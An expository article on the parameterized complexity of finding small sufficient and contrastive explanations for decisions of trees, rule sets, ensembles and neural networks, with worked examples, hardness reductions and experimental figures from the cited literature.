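# The parameterized complexity of finding small explanations for classifier decisions

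## What counts as an explanation, and how its cost is measured

A classifier is a function that takes a list of input values and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a loan model returns "approve" or "refuse". One way to explain a single decision is to point to a small set of inputs, either ones whose values alone settle the decision or ones whose values would have to change for the decision to change. Both kinds of explanation have exact logical definitions, so finding a smallest one is a well-defined computational problem, and it is hard for most types of classifier. Parameterized complexity studies whether such a problem becomes feasible when a particular quantity is small, such as the size of the explanation or the number of rules in the classifier.

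*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates two kinds of explanation with an imagined journal whose editors let a machine-learning system decide which papers to accept. A sufficient reason for a rejection might be that the paper had more than ten pages and a font below 11 points, because the system rejects every such paper whatever else it contains. A contrastive explanation might be that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas.

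### Definitions

A feature is one input variable of a classifier. Most of the theory assumes features with two values, 0 and 1, and two classes, also 0 and 1. Assuming only two classes loses little generality. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) note that their hardness proofs and their algorithms for single models carry over to any number of classes. They leave open whether their algorithms for groups of models that vote do too.

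Let f be a classifier, x an input with n features, and S a subset of those features. A completion is any input that has the same values as x on S. If the features are binary, there are 2^(n−|S|) completions. The set S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if f returns that decision on every completion. Ordyniak and colleagues, like many others, call such a set an abductive explanation.

A set S of features is a contrastive explanation if the decision can be changed by changing only features in S. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) compare this condition with the one for sufficient reasons. S is a sufficient reason if, for every input z, taking x on S and z elsewhere preserves the decision, while S is a contrastive explanation if, for at least one z, taking z on S and x elsewhere changes it. They also connect contrastive explanations to the counterfactual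 explanations of the applied literature, which are nearby inputs with a different outcome. The two coincide if distance is the number of changed features.

The set of all n features is always a sufficient reason, but it is useless as an explanation, so size matters. An explanation is subset-minimal if removing any feature would stop it from being an explanation, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. Every minimum explanation is subset-minimal, but not every subset-minimal explanation is minimum. Both notions also have global versions, which explain a class instead of an input. A global explanation of class 0 is a choice of values for some features that forces the decision 0 on every input with those values. Under these strict definitions, a single completion with a different decision disqualifies a sufficient reason. A relaxed variant requires only that most completions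 agree.

### A worked example

Ordyniak and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a classifier on three features, x, y and z. It has four rules, and the first one that applies gives the decision.

1. If x = 1 and y = 1, then 0.
2. Else if x = 0 and z = 0, then 1.
3. Else if y = 0 and z = 1, then 0.
4. Else 1.

Three features allow eight inputs:

| x | y | z | Rule that applies | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
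| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The input to explain is x = 0, y = 0, z = 1, with decision 0. If we fix y = 0 and z = 1 and leave x open, the two completions are the input itself and x = 1, y = 0, z = 1. Both receive 0, so {y, z} is a sufficient reason. Any set without z allows the completion x = 0, y = 0, z = 0, and any set without y allows x = 0, y = 1, z = 1, both of which receive 1. Every sufficient reason must therefore contain both y and z, so no other has size two or less.

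The same two completions give the contrastive explanations. Changing y alone or z alone turns the decision from 0 to 1, so {y} and {z} are each contrastive. Changing x alone leaves the decision at 0, so {x} is not.

The sufficient reason {y, z} must contain a feature from each contrastive explanation. A set S fails to be a sufficient reason exactly when changing only features outside S can alter the decision, which means that some contrastive explanation lies entirely outside S. So the sufficient reasons of an input are exactly the sets that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Such a set is called a hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and the problem of finding a small hitting set is used below as a benchmark for difficulty.

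### Five kinds of model

The four rules form a decision list, which is a sequence of rules that each have a condition and a class. The last rule has an empty condition, so every input receives a decision. The order of the rules matters. Other types of model can represent the same eight decisions, so the types are easy to compare.

A decision set is an unordered collection of conditions with a default class. An input that meets none of the conditions receives the default class, and any other input receives the opposite class. The example can be written as a decision set with default class 1 and the two conditions "x = 1 and y = 1" and "y = 0 and z = 1". Rule 2 of the list is not needed.

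A decision tree has a feature at every inner node and a class at every leaf. An input follows the branches that match its values from the root down to a leaf. In one example, the root tests y. If y = 1, the tree tests x next and assigns class 0 when x = 1 and class 1 when x = 0. If y = 0, it tests z next and assigns class 0 when z = 1 and class 1 when z = 0. Three inner nodes and four leaves are enough to represent this classifier.

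A majority ensemble is a collection of models of one type that returns the class chosen by more than half of them. Random forests are ensembles of decision trees. Three small trees reproduce the example. The first returns 0 when x = 1, the second when z = 1, and the third when x = y, and each returns 1 otherwise. On the input x = 0, y = 0, z = 1, the votes are 1, 0 and 0, so the ensemble returns 0.

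A multilayer perceptron is a plain feed-forward neural network. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a fixed function to every entry. In the networks that Barceló and colleagues analyse, the hidden layers use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output is 1 if the final total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units are enough here. ReLU(x + y − 1) equals 1 only when x and y are both 1, ReLU(z − y) equals 1 only when y = 0 and z = 1, and the output unit subtracts both from 0.5.

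Without the hidden layer, the network is a single perceptron, a linear model, and no perceptron can produce this table. The inputs (0,1,1) and (1,0,0) receive 1, while (0,0,1) and (1,1,0) receive 0. Each pair adds up to (1,1,1), so both pairs have the same total weight. But that total would have to be at least twice the threshold for the first pair and less than twice the threshold for the second, which is impossible.

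In all these versions {y, z} remains the smallest sufficient reason, because the definitions depend only on which inputs receive which decision. The form of the model does affect how hard the explanation is to find. With three features one can write out the table, but with 100 features the table has about 10^30 rows, so an algorithm has to exploit the structure of the tree, the rules or the network. Networks have little such structure. Barceló and colleagues prove that any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can be converted into a multilayer perceptron without a large increase in size. For example, an AND of n inputs becomes a ReLU unit with all weights 1 and bias −(n−1). The known difficulties of reasoning about Boolean formulas therefore also arise in explaining networks.

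### Guessing and checking

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions, so instead of searching for a smallest explanation, we ask whether a given input has a sufficient reason with at most k features. A fast method for finding a smallest explanation would also answer this question quickly, so if the question is hard, the search is hard too. The class P consists of the easy questions, those that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input length.

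NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time. Whether a contrastive explanation with at most k features exists is such a question for every classifier that runs in polynomial time. The proof is the set of features, and one checks it by flipping their values, running the classifier once and seeing whether the decision has changed.

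A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. For the question of whether a set S of features is a sufficient reason, that proof is a single completion with a different decision. Confirming that S is sufficient may require ruling out every such completion. If S fixes ten of 100 binary features, there are 2^90 completions, about 1.2 × 10^27. Some models allow a shortcut, such as decision trees, where one only has to check the leaves that remain reachable, but no fast method is known in general.

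Finding a smallest sufficient reason combines the two difficulties. A solver has to guess a set of at most k features and then check that the set is sufficient, which is itself a coNP question about all completions. Problems that ask whether something exists that works in every case belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each further alternation between "exists" and "for all" adds a level. This level is equivalent to NP for a solver that can also consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. For models that allow a fast check of sufficiency, the problem is in NP.

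A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that P, NP and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy differ, though nearly all complexity theorists believe they do. Every hardness result in this field depends on an assumption of this kind.

### Ranking models by the cost of explaining them

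Barceló and colleagues used these classes in the paper that led to the present line of work. Bassan and colleagues count that paper among the earliest on the complexity of sufficient and contrastive explanations, and Ordyniak and colleagues credit it with the idea of measuring a model's explainability by computational complexity. Before then, the claim that decision trees or linear models are more interpretable than deep networks was folklore and had not been formalized.

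This definition compares two types of model on one question, such as "is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?". The first type is strictly more interpretable in terms of complexity if the question lies in some complexity class for that type and is hard for a strictly larger class (on the usual assumptions) for the second. By this standard, trees and perceptrons both rank above multilayer perceptrons for the smallest sufficient reason and the smallest change, which agrees with the folklore. The order between trees and perceptrons depends on the question.

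The ranking measures how hard an explanation is to compute, not how easy it is to understand. An explanation found in polynomial time may have 400 features and be unreadable. Barceló and colleagues say explicitly that they are testing how far a formal notion of interpretability agrees with a subjective one, and that they do not offer the definitive notion. They also note that their main results concern the worst case over all models of a type, and they call for work on the parameters that determine how hard a model is to explain in practice. Ordyniak and colleagues studied such parameters for trees, rules and their ensembles. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), an overview of contrastive explanations, reports that the complexity varies greatly with the model and the type of explanation, and is unknown in many cases.

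### When one quantity stays small

Classical complexity theory measures running time only as a function of the input length n. Parameterized complexity also considers, separately, how running time depends on a number k, called the parameter. Two graph problems, which Barceló and colleagues also use as their introduction, show why this is useful. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that contains at least one end of every edge. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two are joined by an edge. Deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most k nodes and deciding whether it has a clique of k nodes are both NP-complete, so the classical theory classes them as equally hard.

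A simple search can find a vertex cover of at most k nodes. It picks any edge with neither end in the cover yet. At least one of the two ends must be added, so the search tries each in turn and continues with the edges that remain uncovered. It stops after k choices, so the search tree has at most 2^k branches, and the work on each is roughly proportional to the size of the graph. In a graph of 10,000 nodes, for example, ten nodes can cover fewer than 100,000 edges, so for k = 10 a graph with more can be rejected immediately. Otherwise, nodes and edges together number at most about 110,000. Multiplying this by 2^10 = 1,024 gives about 113 million steps, which take a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer.

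The obvious way to find a clique of k nodes is to try every set of k nodes. A graph of 10,000 nodes has about 2.7 × 10^33 sets of ten, each with 45 pairs to inspect. At a billion sets per second, the search would take nearly 10^17 years. According to *Hard Clique Formulas for Resolution* (2026), the best known method uses fast matrix multiplication to lower the running time from n^k to n^(kω/3), with ω below 2.37. For n = 10,000 and k = 10, this reduces 10^40 to about 4 × 10^31, which is still impractical.

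Increasing k from 10 to 11 doubles the running-time bound for vertex cover but multiplies the number of candidate cliques by about 900. Doubling the number of nodes at k = 10 doubles the work for vertex cover but multiplies it by about a thousand for clique.

Vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, meaning that an algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a fixed power of n, where f may be any computable function of k alone. Brute force for clique only places it in XP, the class of problems solvable in time n^f(k), which is polynomial for each fixed k but has an exponent that grows with k. Membership in FPT does not guarantee a fast algorithm, since f can be enormous; with f(k) = 2^(2^k), k = 10 gives a number with 309 digits. But better algorithms can reduce f. Harris and Narayanaswamy (2022), in *A faster algorithm for Vertex Cover parameterized by solution size*, reduced the factor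 for vertex cover to 1.25284^k, from the 1.2738^k that had stood for more than a decade. At k = 100 the newer factor is about 6 × 10^9, compared with about 10^30 for the simple branching method.

There is evidence that clique is not FPT, and it has the same form as the evidence that NP-hard problems lie outside P. Every problem in a large class called W[1] can be reduced to clique while keeping the new parameter below some function of the old one, so an FPT algorithm for clique would yield one for every problem in the class. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as clique under such reductions. A stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, is that satisfiability of formulas with three literals per clause needs time exponential in the number of variables. *Improved Hardness of Approximating k-Clique under ETH* (2023) notes that, under this hypothesis, no algorithm finds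 k-cliques in time f(k) times n to a power that grows more slowly than k. The exponent of brute force could then be improved by at most a constant factor.

The standard problem for the next class up, W[2], is hitting set, in which we are given a family of sets and must decide whether some k elements include at least one from every set. Vertex cover is the special case in which each set has two members, the ends of an edge. The branching method still works if each set has at most d members, but with d^k branches instead of 2^k, which is 59,049 for d = 3 and k = 10. Without a limit on the size of the sets, there is no limit on the number of branches, and the method fails. Checking a solution also takes more work than for clique, because every set in the family must be checked, however many there are, whereas checking a clique of ten nodes involves only 45 pairs, however large the graph. Researchers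 believe that W[2]-hard problems are strictly harder than those in W[1], and that neither kind is FPT.

The worst result for a parameter is para-NP-hardness, which means that the problem is NP-hard even when the parameter is fixed at some constant. For example, graph colouring is para-NP-hard when the parameter is the number of colours, because it is NP-hard to decide whether three colours are enough to give neighbouring nodes different colours. Even an XP algorithm for this parameter would therefore imply P = NP. Para-coNP-hardness is defined in the same way for coNP. For explanations, the constant can be zero. The empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the classifier returns the same decision on every input, and checking this is coNP-hard for some types of model.

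A complexity result of this kind applies to a problem together with its parameter. The same explanation problem can be para-coNP-hard when the only parameter is the size of the explanation and FPT when the parameter is the number of rules. Several parameters can also be combined by taking their sum, and Ordyniak and colleagues consider 2,304 combinations of problem, variant and parameter for trees, rules and their ensembles. They do not need a separate proof for each combination, because some results imply others. An FPT algorithm stays FPT when a further parameter is added, an algorithm for ensembles also handles a single model, and a method for finding minimum explanations also finds subset-minimal ones. Hardness carries over in the opposite direction, from the single model to the ensemble and from the subset-minimal explanation to the minimum one.

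## A minimal explanation against the smallest one

A subset-minimal sufficient reason is usually much easier to find than a minimum one because sufficiency is monotone. A sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added to it, since fixing more features only removes completions, and the remaining ones still receive the same decision.

### Deleting features one at a time

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use monotonicity in a short procedure, which they apply to neural networks.

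1. Let S be the set of all n features, and put the features in some order.
2. Take the next feature i and ask a checker whether S without i is still a sufficient reason.
3. If it is, remove i from S. Otherwise keep i.
4. After the last feature, return S.

This takes exactly n calls to the checker. For a decision tree, the checker can go through the leaves that remain reachable. For a network, it can be a solver that searches for a completion with a different decision.

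One pass is enough. Suppose the procedure kept feature i because some set T, which did not contain i, failed the check. Later steps only remove features, so the final S without i is a subset of T. If that subset were sufficient, T would be too. So no feature or group of features can be removed from the final S. The argument fails for relaxed sufficient reasons, which need to hold only for most completions, because they are not monotone.

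In the three-feature example of the previous section, with the order x, y, z, the first call shows that x can be removed, and the next two show that y and z must stay. The result, {y, z}, also happens to be the minimum.

### How large the result can be

The result depends on the order in which the procedure tries the features, and a bad order can give a set much larger than the smallest one. For example, suppose a classifier returns 1 if x1 = 1 or if all of x2, …, xn are 1, and every feature of the input is 1. The set {x1} is a sufficient reason of size 1. But if the procedure tries x1 first, it removes it, because the other features are sufficient without it. It then cannot remove anything else, since a completion could set both x1 and the freed feature to 0. It returns the remaining n−1 features, which is 99 features when n = 100.

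For this classifier, any order that does not begin with x1 gives {x1}, so a random order fails with probability 1/n. For some other classifiers, a random order usually fails. Suppose there are 100 features, and the classifier returns 1 if ten special features are all 1 or if at least 50 of the other 90 are 1. On the all-ones input, the ten special features are the minimum sufficient reason. The procedure finds them only if the first 41 features it tries are all ordinary ones, which happens in about 0.4% of random orders. Otherwise it returns 50 ordinary features.

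Trying every order is not practical either. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that a single input can have on the order of 2^n/√n subset-minimal sufficient reasons. For example, suppose a classifier returns 1 when at least 50 of 100 features are 1. Every set of 50 features is then a subset-minimal sufficient reason for the all-ones input, and there are about 10^29 such sets.

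The order of deletion also affects whether the explanation makes sense to a person. Ignatiev and colleagues explained how a network recognised handwritten digits. When they deleted pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation that remained was the bottom of the image. It was logically correct but gave little idea of why the image showed a 1 or a 3. They found the result more reasonable when they deleted the pixels farthest from the centre first.

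### The classical results

Barceló and colleagues determined how hard the main questions are for three types of model. One is the free binary decision diagram, which generalises the decision tree by letting branches merge, provided no path tests the same feature twice.

| Question | Free binary decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a given set a sufficient reason? | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
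| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | in P | complete for the second level |
| Can changing at most k features change the decision? | in P | in P | NP-complete |

For perceptrons, a greedy method solves both search problems. Suppose the perceptron returns 1, so its total (the weighted sum plus the bias) is at least zero. Leaving a feature open can lower the total by the absolute value of its weight if the feature's current value favours the decision, and cannot lower it otherwise. A set of fixed features is therefore a sufficient reason exactly when the possible reductions from all the open features add up to no more than the current total. The best k features to fix are the k with the largest possible reductions.

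A linear classifier with weights 6, −4, 3, 2 and 1 and a bias of −6 gives the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 a total of 6 + 3 + 2 − 6 = 5. Changing the features can lower this total by 6, 4, 3, 2 and 0 respectively. If only the first feature is fixed, the others can lower the total by 9, which is too much. If the first two are fixed, the others can lower it by exactly 5, so the decision holds, and the minimum explanation has size two. Working from left to right, the deletion procedure removes the second feature and keeps the first, third and fourth, one more than the minimum. Working from the smallest loss to the largest, it finds the minimum. The same ranking gives the smallest change that reverses the decision, which is setting the first feature to 0 and lowering the total to −1.

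For decision diagrams, an algorithm can compute the smallest change from the leaves upwards. It labels each node with the smallest number of changes needed to get from that node to a leaf with the opposite decision. This label is the smaller of two values: the label of the child on the branch that the input takes, and 1 plus the label of the other child.

For neural networks, finding the smallest change that flips a decision is at least as hard as finding a smallest vertex cover. Given a graph, we can build a network with one binary feature per node that returns 1 if every edge has at least one endpoint with value 1, and 0 otherwise. At the all-zeros input, the smallest set of features whose change turns the decision from 0 to 1 is a smallest vertex cover.

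### The gap for trees and networks

Decision trees show the gap between the two kinds of minimality most clearly. For a tree with 100 features and 1,000 leaves, the deletion procedure inspects at most 100,000 leaves. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard, even though each candidate is easy to check. (It is also W[2]-hard when the parameter is the size of the explanation.)

The proof by Barceló and colleagues starts from a directed graph without cycles. A dominating set in such a graph is a set of nodes such that every node outside it has an incoming edge from a node inside it. Deciding whether the graph has a dominating set of at most k nodes is NP-complete. The proof numbers the nodes so that every edge runs from a lower number to a higher one, and gives each node a binary feature. The decision tree reads the features from the highest number down until it meets a 0, say at node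 i. It then returns 1 if some node with an edge into i has value 1, and 0 otherwise. If every feature is 1, it returns 1.

The input to explain has every feature set to 1, and its sufficient reasons are exactly the dominating sets. If the fixed features form a dominating set, the first 0 must occur at a node outside the set. That node has an incoming edge from a fixed node, whose value is 1, so the tree returns 1. If the fixed features do not form a dominating set, some open node i has no incoming edge from a fixed node. Setting the features above i to 1 and all other open features, including i, to 0 makes the tree return 0.

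For networks, finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason takes n coNP checks. Finding a minimum one requires deciding whether there exists a small set that works for all completions. A failed check rules out a set and its subsets but no other set of the same size, and 100 features give about 1.7 × 10^13 sets of ten. Barceló and colleagues prove that no shortcut avoids this combination of "exists" and "for all" in general. They do this by translating into networks a problem about shortest logical conditions that was already known to be complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

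### Models that are hard even to check

For decision sets, decision lists and majority ensembles, finding even a subset-minimal sufficient reason is hard. The deletion procedure still needs only n calls, but each call may take exponential time. No other method can avoid the difficulty, because any method that finds subset-minimal sufficient reasons also determines whether a classifier always returns the same decision, which is exactly when the empty set is a sufficient reason. Ordyniak and colleagues call the problem of deciding this the homogeneous model problem and base many of their hardness proofs on it.

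A decision set with default class 0 returns 1 whenever at least one of its conditions applies. It returns 1 on every input exactly when its conditions cover all inputs, and deciding whether they do is a standard coNP-complete problem. A decision list can reproduce any decision set by listing the conditions first and the default last, so the problem is at least as hard for decision lists.

This difficulty arises for ensembles of trees but not for single trees. Given a formula with m clauses of three literals each, we can build a small tree for each clause that returns 1 when the clause holds, and add m−1 trees that always return 0. A majority of the 2m−1 trees returns 1 only if all m clauses hold, so the ensemble returns 0 on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

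### Hitting sets

The sufficient reasons are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, so a minimum sufficient reason is a minimum hitting set. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove that the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The result follows from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. The duality holds when contrastive explanations may lead to any other class, but not when there are more than two classes and the user asks about one in particular.

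The paper's running example shows why the relation is useful. A decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip a book. Long books are skipped, short ones in a new thread are read, and short ones in a follow-up thread are read only if the author is known. The input is a short book by a known author in a new thread, and the prediction is "reads". The prediction changes if the length changes, or if the author and the thread both change, so the subset-minimal contrastive explanations are {length} and {author, thread}. Their minimal hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}. Both are sufficient reasons, the second because the tree predicts that the user reads any short book by a known author, whatever the thread. The paper gives {length, thread} as the only sufficient reason, "by inspection of the decision tree", since those are the features on the path to the leaf.

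A contrastive explanation with a single feature is especially informative, because every sufficient reason must contain that feature. With n binary features, we can find all such explanations by running the classifier n times, each time changing a different feature of the original input.

### Searching for the minimum with hitting sets

An input can have exponentially many contrastive explanations, so it may be impossible to list them all before looking for a smallest hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) avoid listing them all by collecting them only as needed.

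1. Start with an empty list of contrastive explanations.
2. Find a smallest set h that shares a feature with every explanation on the list.
3. Check whether h is a sufficient reason. If it is, return it.
4. If it is not, the checker supplies a completion with a different decision. Add the features on which that completion differs from the input to the list, and return to step 2.

The features added in step 4 form a contrastive explanation that shares no features with h, so the same h cannot be chosen again. The set returned is a minimum because every sufficient reason must contain a feature from every set on the list, and h is the smallest set that does. The list may still be far from complete when h is returned.

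For the classifier "x1, or all the rest", the subset-minimal contrastive explanations at the all-ones input are the pairs {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, ..., {x1, xn}. Suppose the solver reduces each counterexample to one of these pairs. The first check, of the empty set, might yield {x1, x2}. If the solver then tries {x2}, the second check might yield {x1, x3}. The only feature in both pairs is x1, so the solver tries {x1} next, and the third check confirms that it is an explanation. With n = 100, the solver has seen two of the 99 pairs, though it also needs some further calls to reduce the counterexamples.

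The number of rounds is still exponential in the worst case, and step 2 is itself NP-hard. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) mentions an alternative that makes only a linear number of calls, but to an oracle for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The hitting-set method needs only a constraint solver for the checks and an optimiser for the hitting sets, both of which already exist.

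In the 2018 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units on twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features, and allowed 30 minutes to explain all the samples in a dataset. The deletion procedure finished on all twelve datasets and the hitting-set method on nine. On those nine, the subset-minimal explanations were on average between 2% and 32% larger than the minimum ones. The largest relative difference was in a dataset of votes in the US Congress, where subset-minimal explanations averaged 4.56 features and minimum ones 3.46. In a hepatitis dataset the averages were 11.42 and 9.39, and finding a minimum explanation took 2.89 seconds on average, compared with 0.06 for a subset-minimal one. These differences in size are far smaller than the factor of 99 in the constructed example, but the comparison excludes the three datasets on which the minimum search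 ran out of time. For images of digits with 784 pixels, deletion took about 53 seconds on average, while the search for a minimum never finished within an hour.

The duality also allows a solver to list every subset-minimal explanation of an input, which makes it easy to pick out the smallest. Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) do this by searching for sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations at the same time. Each candidate hitting set either is a sufficient reason or leads to a new contrastive explanation. They applied the method to ensembles with 50 trees of depth 3 per class. On Compas, a dataset about reoffending, an input had on average 2.5 sufficient reasons and 4.6 contrastive explanations, and listing them all took 0.1 seconds. On a German credit dataset, the averages were 59 and 67, and listing them took 748 solver calls and 17 seconds per input.

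## Explanation size as the parameter

People want short explanations, so the obvious first parameter is k, the number of features in the explanation. Someone who will read at most five features only needs to know whether an explanation that short exists. How much easier a small k makes the search depends on the type of model and on whether the explanation is a sufficient reason or a contrastive one.

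### Trying every small set

The simplest search for a sufficient reason tries every set of k features and checks each one. It can ignore smaller sets, because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added. With n features there are at most n^k sets, so if each check takes polynomial time, the problem is in XP. Ordyniak and colleagues prove this for decision trees, where the check only inspects the leaves that remain reachable.

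For 1,000 features and a million checks per second, the search takes this long:

| k | Sets of k features | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 166 million | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 41 billion | 11.5 hours |
| 5 | 8.25 trillion | 95 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 43 years |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 8 billion years |

Doubling the number of features at k = 5 multiplies the work by about 32.

Some inputs have contrastive explanations that consist of a single feature. Every sufficient reason must contain each of these features, so the search can include them from the start. With 1,000 features, k = 5 and two such features, the search only has to choose the other three from the remaining 998, which reduces the number of possible sets from 8.25 trillion to 165 million. But many inputs have no such features, so this does not improve the worst case.

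A global explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees a class for every input that has them. The search must therefore choose values as well as features, which multiplies the number of candidates by 2^k, to 264 trillion for k = 5. The problem remains in XP for decision trees.

### From hitting sets to decision trees

The sufficient reasons of an input are the hitting sets of its contrastive explanations. Conversely, for any family of sets, Ordyniak and colleagues construct a classifier and an input whose sufficient reasons are exactly the hitting sets of the family. They use this construction to show that k alone probably does not make the problem FPT. The construction has four steps.

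1. Create one binary feature for each element.
2. Code each set as an input that has 1 for the elements in the set and 0 for all others.
3. Build a model that returns 1 on exactly these inputs and 0 on every other input.
4. Ask for a sufficient reason with at most k features for the all-zeros input, which receives 0.

Take the elements a, b, c, d and e and the following four sets:

| Set | a | b | c | d | e |
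|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {c, d} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {a, d, e} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {b, e} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model returns 1 on these four inputs and 0 on the other 28. Fixing b and d at 0 rules out all four, because each has a 1 in column b or column d. All eight completions therefore receive 0, so {b, d} is a sufficient reason. It is also a hitting set of the family. If we fix a and c at 0 instead, the input that codes {b, e} is still a completion and receives 1, so {a, c} is not a sufficient reason. It is also not a hitting set, because it misses {b, e}.

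The same argument works for any family. Fixing a feature at 0 rules out every coded set that contains the corresponding element, so a set of features is sufficient exactly when fixing them all at 0 rules out every coded set. In the example, no element belongs to all four sets, so one feature is not enough. The smallest explanations have two features, and the only ones are {b, d} and {c, e}. If the deletion procedure removes b and c first, it misses both and stops at {a, d, e}.

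The proof also needs a decision tree that represents this model and is not too large. Ordyniak and colleagues start with a single leaf of class 0 and add the coded inputs one at a time. Each new input leads to a leaf of class 0, which they replace with a chain of tests on the remaining features. An input that passes every test in the chain reaches a leaf of class 1. Each set adds at most n inner nodes. The tree for the example has 15 inner nodes and 16 leaves, and a family of 500 sets over 1,000 elements needs at most 500,000 inner nodes.

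Because k is the same in both problems, an algorithm that found sufficient reasons for trees in time f(k) times a fixed power of the input length would also find hitting sets within a time bound of that form. So finding a sufficient reason with at most k features is W[2]-hard for decision trees, even if every path tests the features in the same order. Ordyniak and colleagues note that a similar theorem for trees without this ordering restriction also follows from the earlier dominating-set proof by Barceló and colleagues.

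For trees, finding a small sufficient reason can also be translated into hitting set. Each leaf whose class differs from the decision on the input x gives one set, which contains the features on the leaf's path whose required value differs from their value in x. A completion can reach the leaf exactly when none of these features is fixed, so S is a sufficient reason exactly when it contains a feature from every such set. The two problems are therefore equally hard under the parameter k.

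The trees in the hardness proof are deep, since every path to a leaf of class 1 tests all n features. In a tree where no path has more than d tests, each list has at most d features, and the branching method for hitting sets of limited size needs at most d^k branches. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, depth 10 and k = 5, that is 100,000 branches, with at most 1,000 leaves to check in each. These 100 million steps take about a second, however many features the dataset has.

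### Global explanations and the W[1] entry

Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding small sufficient reasons for single trees is W[2]-hard, but their summary table lists the problem as W[1]-hard. The same row of the table also covers two kinds of global explanation, those that force a class and those that rule one out, for which the paper proves only W[1]-hardness. Every W[2]-hard problem is also W[1]-hard, so the row gives the bound that all three problems share.

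The proof for global explanations starts from a version of the clique problem in which each node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The tree has a feature for every node of the graph and a subtree for every pair of colours. An explanation that fixes only k features can force class 0 in all these subtrees only if it sets the features for one node of each colour to 1 and these nodes are all adjacent to one another.

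A small explanation could bypass the subtrees by fixing features near the root, so that no input reaches them. The construction prevents this by including 2^k copies of the subtrees behind separate auxiliary features, which is more than k fixed features can cut off. The tree's size therefore grows with k² × 2^k, a factor of about 100,000 for k = 10 and 10^34 for k = 100.

A reduction between parameterized problems can grow in this way, but one that proves NP-hardness cannot. The global problems for trees are thus not known to be NP-hard, even though a polynomial-time algorithm for them would imply that FPT equals W[1], which hardly anyone believes. Ordyniak and colleagues describe such cases as rare among natural problems.

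The construction also preserves k, so the known limit on clique algorithms carries over. Under the exponential-time hypothesis, no algorithm for global explanations of trees has an exponent that grows more slowly than k. Enumeration is therefore the best possible, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

### Hard already at size zero

Enumeration puts the tree problem in XP only because each check takes polynomial time. For many other models, the check itself is hard even when k is small.

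When k = 0, the only candidate is the empty set, so the question is whether the classifier is constant, meaning it returns the same decision on every input. This is the homogeneous model problem from the previous section. Ordyniak and colleagues show that a classifier is constant exactly when the all-zeros input has no contrastive explanation of any size, and exactly when the empty choice of values is a global explanation of the class this input receives.

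A small decision set shows why constancy is hard to recognise. Its default class is 0, and it returns 1 if any of these conditions holds:

- x = 0 and y = 1
- y = 0 and z = 1
- z = 0 and x = 1
- x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0
- x = 1, y = 1 and z = 1

The first three conditions cover every input whose values are not all equal, and the last two cover the remaining inputs. The classifier therefore always returns 1, so the empty set explains every decision. Without the last condition, the classifier returns 0 on the input 1, 1, 1. The empty set then no longer explains the decision on the all-zeros input, but any single feature does.

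With 100 features, the only exception could be one of about 10^30 inputs. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the question is coNP-hard for decision sets and decision lists even if no condition tests more than three features, and for majority ensembles of trees even if no tree tests more than two. It is also coNP-hard for neural networks, since they can reproduce any Boolean formula.

Finding a sufficient reason with at most k features is therefore para-coNP-hard for all these models, which rules out even an XP algorithm unless P = NP. The problem is also hard for larger fixed values of k. Suppose we add five new features to a decision set with default class 0 and require all five to be 1 in every condition. For an input with decision 1, changing any new feature reverses the decision, so every sufficient reason must contain all five. A sufficient reason with exactly five features exists only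 if the original conditions cover every input, and deciding that is as hard as before.

Fixing k removes one of the two difficulties. For networks, the general problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If k is a constant, there are at most n^k sets, and a "no" answer has a polynomial-size proof that lists, for each set, one completion that changes the decision. The problem is then in coNP.

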